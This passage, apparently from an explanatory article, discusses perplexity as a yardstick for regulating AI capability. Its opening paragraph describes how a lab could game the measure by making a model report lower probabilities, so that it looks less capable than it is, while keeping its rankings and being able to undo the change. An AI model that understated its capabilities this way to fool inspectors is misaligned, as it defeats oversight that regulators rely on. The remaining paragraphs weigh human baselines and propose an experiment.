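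He also argued that perplexity is easy to game. Suppose a model chooses between two possible next words, gives the one it ranks first a probability of 80%, and is right 80% of the time. Its perplexity is about 1.65. If the lab makes it report 60% instead, its perplexity rises to about 1.81, so it looks less capable. But it still ranks the same words first, and the lab can quickly undo the change. Inspectors could learn to correct for this trick, but they would also have to detect whatever trick a lab used next.

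In 2022, researchers at Redwood Research found that even quite small language models predict the next word better than people do, so a limit at the human level would have ruled out models that were worse than people at almost everything else. Altman and Brockman would have to set their limits somewhere beyond human performance, and they couldn't determine from perplexity alone where the danger begins.

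The participants now disagree about whether perplexity tracks the abilities that make a model dangerous, though none of them disputes what perplexity is or how to calculate it. Researchers could test this by taking several models with the same perplexity but different amounts of reinforcement learning and different scaffolds, and comparing how well they break into computers or carry out AI research. If the results were close, Pachocki's yardstick would be much better than Kaplan thinks. If they were far apart, a lab could make its AI far more dangerous without coming any closer to the limit. The researchers would still have to choose which abilities to test, and someone worried about cyberattacks might choose different ones from someone worried about an intelligence explosion.
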